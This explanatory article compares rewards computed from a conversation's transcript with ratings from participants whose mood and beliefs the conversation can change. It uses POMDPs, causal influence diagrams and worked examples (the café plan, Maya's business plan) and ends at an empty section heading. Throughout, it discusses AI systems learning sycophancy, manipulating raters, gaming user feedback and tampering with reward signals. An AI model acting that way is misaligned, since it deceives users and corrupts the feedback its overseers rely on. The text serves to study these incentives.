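# Rewards computed from the transcript and rewards that depend on the rater's changing mental state

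## What are the two kinds of reward?

A conversational AI system can learn from a score that a person or program computes from the transcript of a conversation, or from a score that the participant gives. The difference matters because conversations change people. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for half an hour may come away calmer, angrier, better informed or wrongly convinced, and they give their rating in that state. A stranger who scores the transcript the next day did not take part in the conversation and was not changed by it. Some researchers in AI safety have argued that the participant's score therefore has a distinctive flaw, because it can reward a system for changing the person who gives it.

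### Learning from a score

The system in training is a policy, a rule that draws each message from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write the conversation as alternating messages. The person opens with o₀, the policy answers with y₁, the person replies with o₁, and so on. A complete conversation is an episode, and its written record, the transcript, contains the policy's messages and normally the person's replies.

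The reward is a number that can come after every turn or once for the whole dialogue; *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes both practices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that messages that led to high rewards become more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated towards the higher-rated ones. When rewards come at several turns, the policy is trained to increase their sum, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A message can therefore receive credit for a reward that comes three turns later because of how it affected the person, and the procedure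 doesn't check why the message scored well.

Training needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second network, called the reward model. People judge a sample of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It then scores whatever the policy writes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) credits the method to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and gives its main appeal as letting people teach a task that they can judge but cannot demonstrate.

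Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between two responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's account of how it trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, uses the standard formula. The reward model gives each response a number r, and training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the response the annotator preferred has a much higher number than the other. After training, r serves as the reward for new text, and no human needs to read that text.

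A user simulator is a language model that plays the user, writing the replies, the ratings or both. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulators because training repeatedly on live users would have been very costly and, in the situations they studied, ethically awkward. But Kenton and colleagues warned that simulated humans have their own quirks, so a policy that does well with them may do badly with real people. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, cites this kind of error in modelling users as its reason for training on real ones.

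### Four scores for one conversation

In an invented case, a woman who is thinking of leaving her job to open a café asks an assistant what it thinks of the plan and what the monthly payment would be on a five-year loan of $60,000 at 8% interest. The assistant correctly answers $1,216.58. It then praises the plan for several turns without mentioning the risks, and she ends the conversation elated and much surer than she was at the start. What score should this conversation get?

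In the café conversation, a program can check the payment using a formula and one number from the transcript, neither of which praise for the café can change, but it can't judge the rest of the conversation. Scores computed this way work best when success is clearly defined, such as a win or loss in chess, the example Kenton and colleagues give. They add that such a simple signal may not exist for more complex tasks, especially training a system that talks. Nie and colleagues see the same divide in the industry, where systems built for practical tasks have rewards that a machine can verify, while social chat has ambiguous and subjective aims.

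A language model can judge the whole log if the developer gives it the transcript and an instruction, such as to decide whether the assistant behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini this way to filter bad conversations out of their training data, and in one version it rated harm from 1 to 5. The log given to such a judge includes the praise and the woman's delighted replies and leaves out the risks. The model may judge the log poorly, but the conversation doesn't change its weights, and it keeps no memory of that log when it judges the next one.

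A paid annotator can read the same log. In what Nie and colleagues call static annotation, the annotator receives a description of the AI character, the conversation history and the latest response or responses, then answers set questions, ranks alternatives or rewrites a weak reply. The assistant's encouragement was addressed to the person opening a café, not to this annotator. Williams and colleagues also point out that the policy generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average. Reading the log can still affect the annotator, though, so a human judge is less protected from influence than a formula.

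The reward can also come from the woman pressing thumbs up. Like the others, she can see the words of the conversation, but her rating also depends on her elation, her new certainty and whatever she had hoped to hear. The conversation could have changed all of these, and here it did. If she had had the same conversation, word for word, on an afternoon when nothing could cheer her up, the transcript would have been identical, but she might have pressed thumbs down.

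Annotators, paid or not, count as outside annotators only if they took no part in the conversation they rate. Nie and colleagues also use interactive-chat annotation, in which paid annotators talk with the character themselves and rate its responses after each turn, so these annotators are participants just as the woman is. Williams and colleagues make the same exception for early work at Anthropic in which annotators chatted with the model they were rating, because such a conversation reveals information about the annotator that a policy could use.

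The program, the language-model judge and the outside annotator all produce a *transcript-dependent reward* if each is a fixed evaluator, meaning that the policy cannot change how it scores. The thumbs up is a *mental-state-dependent reward* because the same transcript can earn different scores depending on the participant's mental state. Here, "mental state" means anything in the person that affects the rating and can change during the conversation, mainly beliefs, mood and expectations.

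### The claim about changing people

The claim is that a system is rewarded for changing a participant's mental state only if its score depends on that change. The woman gave a thumbs-up because she was elated. A fixed evaluator that favored warm language would have given the same score whether she was elated or bored. Kenton and colleagues described an early version of this idea in their concern about "feedback tampering", in which a system manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback. They suggested that perhaps one person should talk to the system and another should evaluate it.

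A reward computed from the transcript can still be a bad one. An annotator who favors flattery will teach a policy to flatter, even if no one's mental state changes.

A rater can also give an undeserved thumbs up without having changed her mind. In the older literature that Williams and colleagues draw on, "tampering" means modifying the process that produces the reward, while "hacking" or "gaming" means exploiting a flaw already in it. They call the behavior in their own experiments "feedback gaming" because it seemed more natural to say that the policy exploited how their simulated users gave feedback than that it rewrote it, though they concede that the mathematics would allow either description. The café example shows why the line is hard to draw in practice. The woman's thumbs up looks the same whether she arrived wanting to hear that her plan was good, and the praise suited her as she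 was, or she arrived in doubt and the praise changed her by removing that doubt.

The claim also needs conditions, because in some cases it is not obvious whether changing the person's mental state still increases the reward. Transcripts usually contain the person's replies, so if the person is elated, the outside judge reads elated replies. Outside judges may also be swayed by a persuasive text. A reward model trained on thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings computes its score from text alone, so its reward seems to depend only on the transcript, but the people who gave those ratings had all just been through a conversation.

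### Why developers want scores from users

Developers could avoid this risk by not using participants' ratings, and for a long time they mostly did. After its initial training on text, a language model usually learned from the judgements of paid outsiders. Williams and colleagues give three reasons for the growing interest in users' own feedback. It is free, so the provider can train the model continuously without paying for manual labelling. It also fits the provider's commercial interests, because satisfied users come back. Finally, it could help the system adapt its language and content to each user.

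Kleine Buening and colleagues note that users' conversations are among the most abundant data that language models produce, and that developers typically discard them. Their method learns from these conversations without rating buttons or labels. It takes the user's next message, such as a complaint that the answer ignored the requested format, and checks which words of the original answer the model would have been more or less likely to produce had it seen that message first. Training then strengthens the words that became more likely and weakens those that became less likely. Training on about 14,000 real conversations modestly raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers.

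*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, makes the more principled argument that annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote, and that their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. So the team trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a response. Users put hearts on only roughly 0.1% of messages, which fits the earlier observation in *Building Task Bots* that real users are often reluctant to give explicit feedback. Meta's chatbot had enough users that the team could still build a training set of a million examples, with hearts deliberately over-represented at 10%.

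Hearts appealed partly for commercial reasons. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, though this correlation doesn't show that the hearted responses made them stay. Han and colleagues then trained two policies with the heart score added to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users. The policy with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the one with three times that weight received 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores from the team's own reward models both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight.

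In 2024, few platforms were publicly known to optimise for user feedback, and the examples Williams and colleagues gave were makers of companion chatbots. That has since changed, and Cursor now describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions with its current coding model, turns them into reward signals and produces a new version every five hours.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update within days. The update had, among other changes, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting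 sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode does not prove the claim about altered minds. Several changes went in at once, and users who already liked agreement would have pushed the model the same way without being changed by it. The episode does show a mental-state-dependent reward operating in a widely used product, where the ordinary checks helped little. The small live test before launch had come back positive because the users in it liked the model.

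Meta's character team (Nie and colleagues), which released its models to the public between July 2024 and April 2025, was more cautious about rewarding users' behaviour. Although its stated goal is engagement, the team kept the preferences of trained annotators as its primary reward. It also tried models that predict users' hearts, thumbs and written comments, and whether the user continues chatting within ten minutes. It judged such models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because a policy could too easily game them, and used two of them only to help select good responses for the training data.

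## How is a conversation modelled with a hidden mental state?

The café conversation earned its thumbs up partly because of the woman's mood and convictions at the end, which the transcript leaves out. A mathematical model of the conversation therefore needs one symbol for the text and another for her mental state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent both. It models sequential choices by a decision maker who cannot see everything that matters.

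### One turn at a time

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a decision maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state then changes at random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision maker does not see the state. It receives an observation, which gives evidence about the state because it is more likely in some states than in others. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, define a POMDP by its states, actions and observations, the probabilities that connect them, a reward, a discount factor and a belief about the starting state.

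For a conversation, the state is a pair (h, m), where h is the transcript so far and m is the participant's mental state. The policy can read h but not m. Each turn has four steps:

1. The policy draws a message a from its distribution π(a | h).
2. The woman reads the message, and her mental state moves from m to m′ with probability T(m′ | m, h, a).
3. She writes a reply o with probability Z(o | m′, h, a).
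4. The message and the reply join the transcript, which becomes h′.

In the second step, the conversation changes the person. T also covers changes that the assistant did not cause, such as boredom or good news by phone. If T did not depend on a, her mood and beliefs would change in the same way whatever the assistant wrote, so no policy could influence her.

A transcript-dependent reward is a function R(h) of the transcript h. A mental-state-dependent reward is a function R(h, m) that gives at least one transcript different scores under two different mental states m. When the same café conversation earned opposite ratings on two afternoons, h was the same and m differed, so only R(h, m) can score the two afternoons differently. The person's mental state still affects R(h) indirectly, because m shapes the replies that go into h.

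### What the policy can infer

The policy cannot see m, but the woman's replies are evidence about it. A belief b(m) gives each possible mental state a probability in the light of the transcript. After a new message and reply, Bayes' rule turns it into

b′(m′) ∝ Z(o | m′, h, a) × Σₘ T(m′ | m, h, a) b(m),

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The sum predicts where the message has probably moved her. The factor Z then corrects the prediction, giving more weight to mental states from which her actual reply was likely.

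*Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs* (Bui, Zwiers and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example. A tutoring program talks to a student whose mood is either positive or negative. It can comfort the student, encourage her, or check her mood with an emotion recogniser that is right 90% of the time. The team chose the probabilities by hand, from common sense and research on recognising emotion. When the program checks, the mood has a 10% chance of flipping by itself. Comforting has a 30% chance of turning a negative mood positive, and encouragement has a 5% chance.

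Suppose the program starts at even odds, checks the student's mood, and gets a negative reading. Its belief that her mood is negative rises to 0.9. If it then comforts her, the chance that her mood is positive goes from 0.10 to 0.35 (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). If it says "Well done!" instead, the chance rises only to 0.14.

The best policy checks how the student feels before choosing whether to comfort or encourage them. Comforting has a reward of 10 if the mood is negative and −10 if it is positive, encouraging has a reward of 5 if the mood is positive and −10 if it is negative, and checking always has a reward of −1. If both moods are equally likely, comforting has an expected reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for checking. But over two turns, without discounting, checking first yields a total of 4.75 on average, while comforting first yields −1 at best.

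This reward depends on the student's mood even though she doesn't rate anything, because the designers set the reward for each mood and action themselves in a table. The best response gets a reward of 10 when she is sad but only 5 when she is happy. None of the three actions makes it worthwhile to upset her on purpose, but only because of the numbers the designers happened to choose, and a different table with the same structure could reward it.

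A chatbot built on a language model reads h rather than calculating this formula. Bui and colleagues cite a result by Åström that a belief can stand in for the whole history of actions and observations. Once T, Z and the starting belief are fixed, h also determines b, so a policy that maps transcripts to messages can suit its messages to the woman's probable mood without explicitly estimating it. There is some evidence that language models can infer a hidden situation from text. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite work by Li and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the board. A board is easier to infer than a mood, though, because the moves determine where every piece is. No transcript fully reveals how someone feels, and on the two café afternoons even a perfect reasoner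 would have held the same belief about two different mental states.

### From hidden goals to hidden preferences

Dialogue researchers took up POMDPs because speech recognition was unreliable. Young and colleagues put its error rate at 15% to 30% of words in many real settings, such as cars and public places. These errors made systems fragile if they acted on a single interpretation of each sentence, but a system that kept a belief over many interpretations could recover. If a caller repeated "the north side" often enough, its probability would rise even if the recogniser garbled each attempt.

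The hidden part of the state in these systems was mainly what the caller wanted. Young and colleagues split the state into the user's goal g, the true content of the latest utterance u, and the dialogue history. Their belief update includes a *goal transition model*, P(g′ | g, a), which gives the probability that the goal has changed. Because this probability depends on the system's action a, the model could already represent a system persuading a caller to choose a different restaurant. In practice, designers often assumed that the goal was fixed, which is a reasonable simplification for a short call to find a hotel. The Hidden Information State model, one of the main systems in the review, normally treats the goal as constant, although systems for negotiation let users change their minds. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) also lets the user's intention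 change depending on the system's last action and the context.

This literature paid less attention to moods. Young and colleagues mention that a designer could make the user's affect a separate part of the state, but say that most approaches of the time roughly kept to goal, utterance and history. Bui and colleagues did add affect, in a system for giving directions, and found that it improved the system's performance provided that the user's mood influenced what the user did. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a recent descendant, LUSTER, which is trained with reinforcement learning to improve both task success and the user's emotional experience. Its user simulator and emotion recogniser share seven labels for the user's emotion, from "satisfied" and "excited" to "fearful" and "abusive". These labels describe expressed emotion. If a fixed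 recogniser infers "satisfied" from the user's words, a score based on that label is still a function of h, even if it seems to measure m.

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, gave researchers a stronger reason to model a hidden state that the system can change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give each user an internal state z, which includes a list of numbers u representing preferences. The recommender shows several items, the user picks one, and z then changes with a probability that depends on its previous value and on the items shown. The recommender has access only to the items it has shown and the user's past choices. To estimate the hidden preferences, the team trained a network to predict each user's next choice, and designed it to estimate u first and base the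 prediction on that estimate. In their simulations, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove a whole group of users towards the same preferences. The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the result concerns what such a recommender would do if people change in that way.

Evans and Kasirzadeh drew the same structure as a diagram, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues adapt in their paper on manipulation. Arrows run from each choice of posts to the user's later states, and from those states to later rewards. Carroll and colleagues warn that drawing such a diagram requires deciding where a person's preferences end and beliefs begin, and that a clean boundary is hard to find. Using the single symbol m for the whole mental state avoids this decision. However, m alone does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, because learning a true fact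 about loans and falling for flattery are both moves from m to m′.

### When the transcript is the whole state

Formal descriptions of chatbot training often include only the text. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, write a conversation as a series of messages, h, so the state contains only those messages.

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) gives an older argument for including the history: "by tracking the *dialogue history* we ensure that the state satisfies the Markov property". That system kept the history alongside probabilities for the user's goals and intents because it had to compress a conversation into a short list of numbers. A language model can take in the whole text of a conversation, so its developers can use the history alone as the state.

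Nothing is mathematically wrong with leaving m out. The probability of the next reply given the transcript and the new message is

P(o | h, a) = Σₘ′ Z(o | m′, h, a) Σₘ T(m′ | m, h, a) b(m),

which is the average over every mental state that fits the text. A policy can learn to exploit these probabilities just as well without a symbol for m. If praise makes warm replies and high ratings more likely, training can pick that up whether or not anyone has written down why.

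A developer who models the conversation with h alone loses information. Suppose 70% of people reply warmly after the assistant praises their plan. Most people may have arrived in doubt and been reassured by the praise, or 70% may have arrived confident and the praise changed nobody. Both explanations can produce the same transcripts in the same proportions, so the developer couldn't distinguish them using logs alone, however many there were. The developer would also have to measure the people, for instance by asking how confident they were before and after. A model whose state is h alone has no variable that these measurements could help estimate.

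If the same transcript gets a thumbs up on Tuesday and a thumbs down on Thursday, a model without the mental state m treats the difference as random error in people's scoring of the text. Some of it is random error, which by definition the assistant did not cause, but the assistant may have caused part of the rest.

### A different reward function for each frame of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the changing rater explicit. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

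- S is the set of states of the world outside the person's head.
- Θ is the set of "reward parameterizations", each written θ.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that state and parameterization together move from s and θ to s′ and θ′ after the action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, and each of them gives a number to every step from s to s′.

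The team calls θ the person's "cognitive state", which can include "anything affecting their evaluation", such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the café conversation, s is the transcript and θ is m. Most importantly, R_θ and R_θ′ can assign different rewards to the same step.

Informally, R_θ is whatever the best available method for learning rewards would produce if someone applied it to the person while they were in state θ. Carroll and colleagues prefer the term "cognitive state" to "preferences" because such methods mix preferences with everything else that affects feedback. For example, a method that takes a weak chess player's moves at face value may conclude that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a mere change of belief as a change in what someone values, but they leave the decision to whoever builds the model. The woman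 with the café plan may always have wanted a business that survives, and changed only her estimate of whether this one would. She presses thumbs up either way, so the training signal is the same.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that the rater has a single true evaluation of the conversation, separate from the effects of her mood. They also argue that nobody could discover such an evaluation even if it existed. A developer would have to correct her feedback for every bias, or make her perfectly informed and impartial before she answered, and they see no practical way to do either.

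The DR-MDP differs from the POMDP in two respects. First, its basic definition takes the reward functions as given and doesn't require θ to be hidden, because it was designed to study what a system should do even if it knew everything about the person. Second, R_θ can score a step from a cognitive state that the person is not in at the time. The function R(h, m) describes the woman's rating in her current state, while R_θ can also describe how she would have judged the conversation that morning, before it began.

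A second objection is that this notation is unnecessary. Since θ affects the reward and changes over time, it could be part of the state, as m is part of (h, m), and one ordinary reward function could depend on it. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of this proposal. The first is that each step should be evaluated using the person's current θ. This rule is definite but questionable, because it would count a manipulated person's approval at full value and ignores, without justification, the θ that the person has immediately after the step. The second reading leaves open which θ to use, so the same question remains in a different notation.

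They concede the technical half of the objection and prove it. For any rule U that scores a complete course of events, including every θ along the way, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. Its states contain the full history of s, θ and a, and its reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U. So θ can always be included in the state, but someone has to choose U first, and the construction doesn't provide a way to choose it.

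Two of their examples show why the choice is hard. In the first, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he never wants to see conspiracy content, and afterwards he always wants it. In the second, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off her sofa to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once energised she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she is tired. Most people would follow Bob's earlier preferences, and many would follow Diana's later ones. No general formula based only on the states, actions, probabilities and rewards can give both answers, because these are identical in the two cases.

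These are questions about what a system ought to do, and using a thumbs-up button settles them without anyone having discussed them, because it records the woman's judgement in whatever state she is in when she presses it. Writing the reward as R(h, m) describes that choice accurately, which is enough to work out what training will reward, but it gives no reason to think that the elated woman is the right judge.

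### When the person comes back

So far the woman has had one conversation. If every training episode starts with a new person whose mental state comes from the same distribution, nothing the assistant does to her can affect a later episode. But real users return, and when she opens a new chat the following week, the transcript h may start empty while her mental state m starts where the last conversation and the days since left it.

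How long a change in someone's mental state lasts depends on what changed. In the tutoring example, the student's mood flips by itself with probability 0.1 at each check, so any effect the program has had on the chance of a positive mood shrinks by a fifth each time, and about a tenth of it remains after ten checks. Bob recovers faster, since he returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing for one step. A belief could last much longer. The woman might stay convinced about her café until she sees the first month's accounts, and her expectation that the assistant will praise her could grow with every visit.

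Because m persists between sessions, there is less reason to treat the current transcript as the whole state. Two people may open with the same sentence although one has never used the assistant and the other has had a month of its encouragement. They will write different things next and rate the assistant differently, for reasons that h does not contain. The mix of such people also depends on how earlier versions of the assistant behaved, so probabilities estimated from last month's users can be wrong for this month's. Young and colleagues warn more generally that omitting relevant history from the state introduces errors into the policy. Adding the logs of earlier sessions to h partly fixes these problems and gives the policy better evidence about m, but what happened to the woman between sessions stays hidden.

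If the first conversation leaves the user fond of the assistant, she may also give the second a thumbs up that a newcomer would not have given the same text. Whether training credits the first conversation for this depends on where the developer ends the episode. If the episode ends when she closes the first chat, all the credit for the later thumbs up goes to the second conversation's messages, and none goes to the messages that made her fond of the assistant.

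## Why does only one kind pay for changing the person?

A policy trained on a reward of the form R(h, m) can score higher by moving the person into a mental state m in which they rate generously. A reward of the form R(h) doesn't depend on m, so if the evaluator also reads only what the assistant wrote, changing the person's mental state doesn't raise the score. A policy can still change people when doing so doesn't raise its reward, and researchers disagree about whether to call that an incentive.

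### Two diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study questions of this sort. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity that training is meant to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can directly affect the second, but an arrow into a square instead shows what information is available when the decision maker chooses.

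When the participant gives the rating, the square is the assistant's message, the circle is her mental state and the diamond is her rating. Arrows run from the message to her mental state and from her mental state to the rating. A third arrow runs directly from the message to the rating, because she also judges the words themselves. The message can therefore raise the rating either directly or by changing her mental state.

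If a fixed evaluator who reads only the assistant's messages does the scoring instead, the arrow from the message to the person's mental state stays, because she still reads the message and it affects her just as much. But the diamond is now the evaluator's score, and its only incoming arrow is from the message, so no arrow runs from her mental state to the score.

Everitt and colleagues draw the same contrast for a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the user's clicks, the posts can affect the reward by changing the user's opinions. Posts that stir strong emotions may then increase the reward, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. If the reward is instead the number of clicks that a separate model predicts, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without the effect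 of earlier posts. A developer might achieve this by training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

### Maya's business plan

This invented example adds numbers to the two diagrams. Maya asks an assistant about her business plan, and the assistant can send one of three messages. Message A is candid, message B is flattery, and message C is as candid as A but adds an idle compliment. Maya rates any message 9 if she ends up elated and 6 if she does not. The fixed evaluator's only input is the assistant's text.

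| Message | Chance that Maya is elated | Her expected rating | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: candid | 0.1 | 6.3 | 8 |
| C: candid, with an idle compliment | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| B: flattery | 0.8 | 8.4 | 5 |

The expected rating for A, for example, is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. Adding the compliment to the candid message raises Maya's expected rating by 1.2 but doesn't change the evaluator's score. Replacing candour with flattery raises her expected rating by another 0.9 and lowers the evaluator's score by 3.

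These comparisons change the words and Maya's mood together, so her ratings may differ because she likes compliments, whatever her mood. To separate the two, we can hold the message fixed and set her mood directly. Nobody can do this to a real person, but it is easy in a model, and causal theorists write it as do(m = elated). With message A held fixed, Maya's rating is 9 when the model makes her elated and 6 when it does not. The difference would also be 3 with either of the other messages. The evaluator gives message A an 8 in both cases.

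The compliment adds 1.2 to her expected rating, which is this 3 multiplied by the extra 0.4 chance of elation. A more realistic Maya might also add half a point for a compliment whatever her mood. The compliment would then add 1.7 to the policy's expected reward, but only 1.2 of that would come from changing her. The other half point would reward the policy for suiting a taste she already had.

### The instrumental control incentive

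Everitt and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition. Let U be the total reward, X some variable in the diagram, and X_d the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d. Then U with X_d put in place of X is the reward that would follow if X behaved as though the decision had been d, while the actual decision kept its other effects. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

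E[U with X_d, under π*] ≠ E[U, under π*],

where both averages depend on what the policy knows when it chooses. The incentive is "instrumental" because control of X is a means to reward and need not be worth anything in itself.

Message B maximizes Maya's expected rating, at 8.4. If she received B but had the mood that A would have produced, the expected rating would fall to 6.3, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her mood. Messages A and C both maximize the evaluator's score, at 8. With either message, the score would still be 8 if Maya had the mood that flattery would have produced.

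The definition applies to a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so it also covers conversations with many turns. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The participant's diagram has such a path through her mental state, but the evaluator's has none.

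An instrumental control incentive on Maya's mood requires a path from the policy's decision, through her mood, to her rating. If she had arrived in a better mood and stayed in it, her rating would have been higher, so a policy would gain if it could set that mood. But no message in this conversation can affect a mood that came before it, so there is no instrumental control incentive on her mood at arrival.

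A path in the diagram allows an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, not that it does. They conclude that a diagram can show that a system has no incentive to influence something, but can never show that it has one. If all three messages left Maya elated with probability 0.5, or if she gave everyone a 7, there would be no incentive even though the path would still exist.

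The missing arrow is enough to show that the fixed evaluator gives no reward for changing Maya, whatever the numbers are. To show that her own rating does reward changing her, we need evidence that messages change people's moods or beliefs and that these changes affect their ratings. Everitt and colleagues also concede that their diagram-based method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, so it could not distinguish a reward that gives 1.2 for a compliment from one that gives 0.01.

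An incentive to manipulate people does not determine whether a system will do so. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on manipulation, note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on a strategy that no small change would improve. A system may also manipulate people without any incentive in its reward, for instance because it learned to imitate manipulative text from the internet.

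### Feedback tampering

In the older work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a simpler test. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes.

Their running example is a small grid on which a program pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. Two tiles set the reward for each rock and each diamond at +1 or −1, and the program can flip each sign by stepping on its tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but a visit to the user's square would correct them. The policy that gets the most observed reward sets both tiles to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Maya's mood resembles these tiles because it is a part of the world that the policy can change and that determines how much reward it gets.

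Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" to mean a system influencing the training or updating of its reward function. Kenton and colleagues applied the term to manipulating a human rater. They count a message as manipulative if the person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, left them in a faulty mental state, or threatened them with a penalty for not complying. For a system in training, "benefit" can mean a higher reward, so nobody has to decide whether the system intends anything.

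Flattering Maya fits this description if her plan is weak and the flattery convinces her that it is strong. The idle compliment is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition includes some harmless entertainment, such as a story that plays on the emotions, and say they would rather know about such cases than miss them.

An instrumental control incentive covers even more, because its definition is not limited to faults. Maya's rating rewards any change in her that raises it, including well-founded confidence she gains from a clear explanation of cash flow.

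Whether a rewarded change in the rater counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues say that a system tampers when its influence breaks the conditions under which the designers hoped the reward would match their intentions. The compliment breaks such a condition if the designers assumed that Maya would rate the advice in the mood in which she arrived, but not if they assumed only that she would rate honestly. The same paper mentions computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. These algorithms already tamper with their reward if the hypothesis is true and their purpose is to serve useful content.

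### Incentives without a path

Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, define an incentive by its results. They compare every policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The person's cognitive state θ would take some course under inaction, and they call the probability distribution over such courses the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy π* does so:

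P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where H is the number of steps. The definition does not require the change in the person to contribute to the reward.

In Maya's case the two definitions can agree. Suppose she would be elated with probability 0.1 if the assistant did nothing. If the reward is her rating, the only optimal message is B, which raises that probability to 0.8, so both definitions find an incentive. If the reward comes from the evaluator, A is one of the optimal messages and leaves the probability at 0.1. At least one optimal policy therefore leaves her as she would have been, and neither definition finds an incentive.

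But suppose the evaluator likes courteous prose and scores the candid message with the compliment at 8.2 instead of 8. That message is now the only optimal one, and sending it raises the chance of elation from 0.1 to 0.5. The evaluator's reward therefore creates an incentive to influence Maya under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but not under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the score stays at 8.2 whatever mood the model puts her in.

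Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example, an objective that rewards a policy only for being as random as possible. The reward has nothing to do with people, but if random actions happen to push people away from their natural course, the researchers would still call this an incentive for influence, because successful training would reliably change the people. They describe their definition as broader and more conservative than the ones based on diagrams.

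Carroll and colleagues' definition isn't broader in every respect, though. Suppose Maya arrives elated and will certainly stay elated if the assistant does nothing, while any message about her plan might sober her. She will rate the exchange 9 if she stays elated, so doing nothing is the only optimal policy. That policy matches the natural course, so there is no incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the optimal policy with inaction. But her rating does reward the assistant for keeping her elated by withholding bad news. This counts as an incentive under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the rating would fall if she had the mood that candid advice would have produced.

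The comparison also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is not obvious when someone has just asked a chatbot a question. If silence left Maya elated with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, even the evaluator's original scores would create an incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because both optimal messages would be more likely than silence to leave her elated. Carroll and colleagues faced the same problem in a clickbait example, where the system had to show either clickbait or news. They had to pick a default, and they admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

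Whether only one kind of reward qualifies depends on what "pay for" means. If it means that changing the participant itself raises the score, which is what the instrumental control incentive captures, only her rating qualifies. If it is enough that high-scoring policies always change her, both kinds of reward can qualify.

### Changing someone as a side effect

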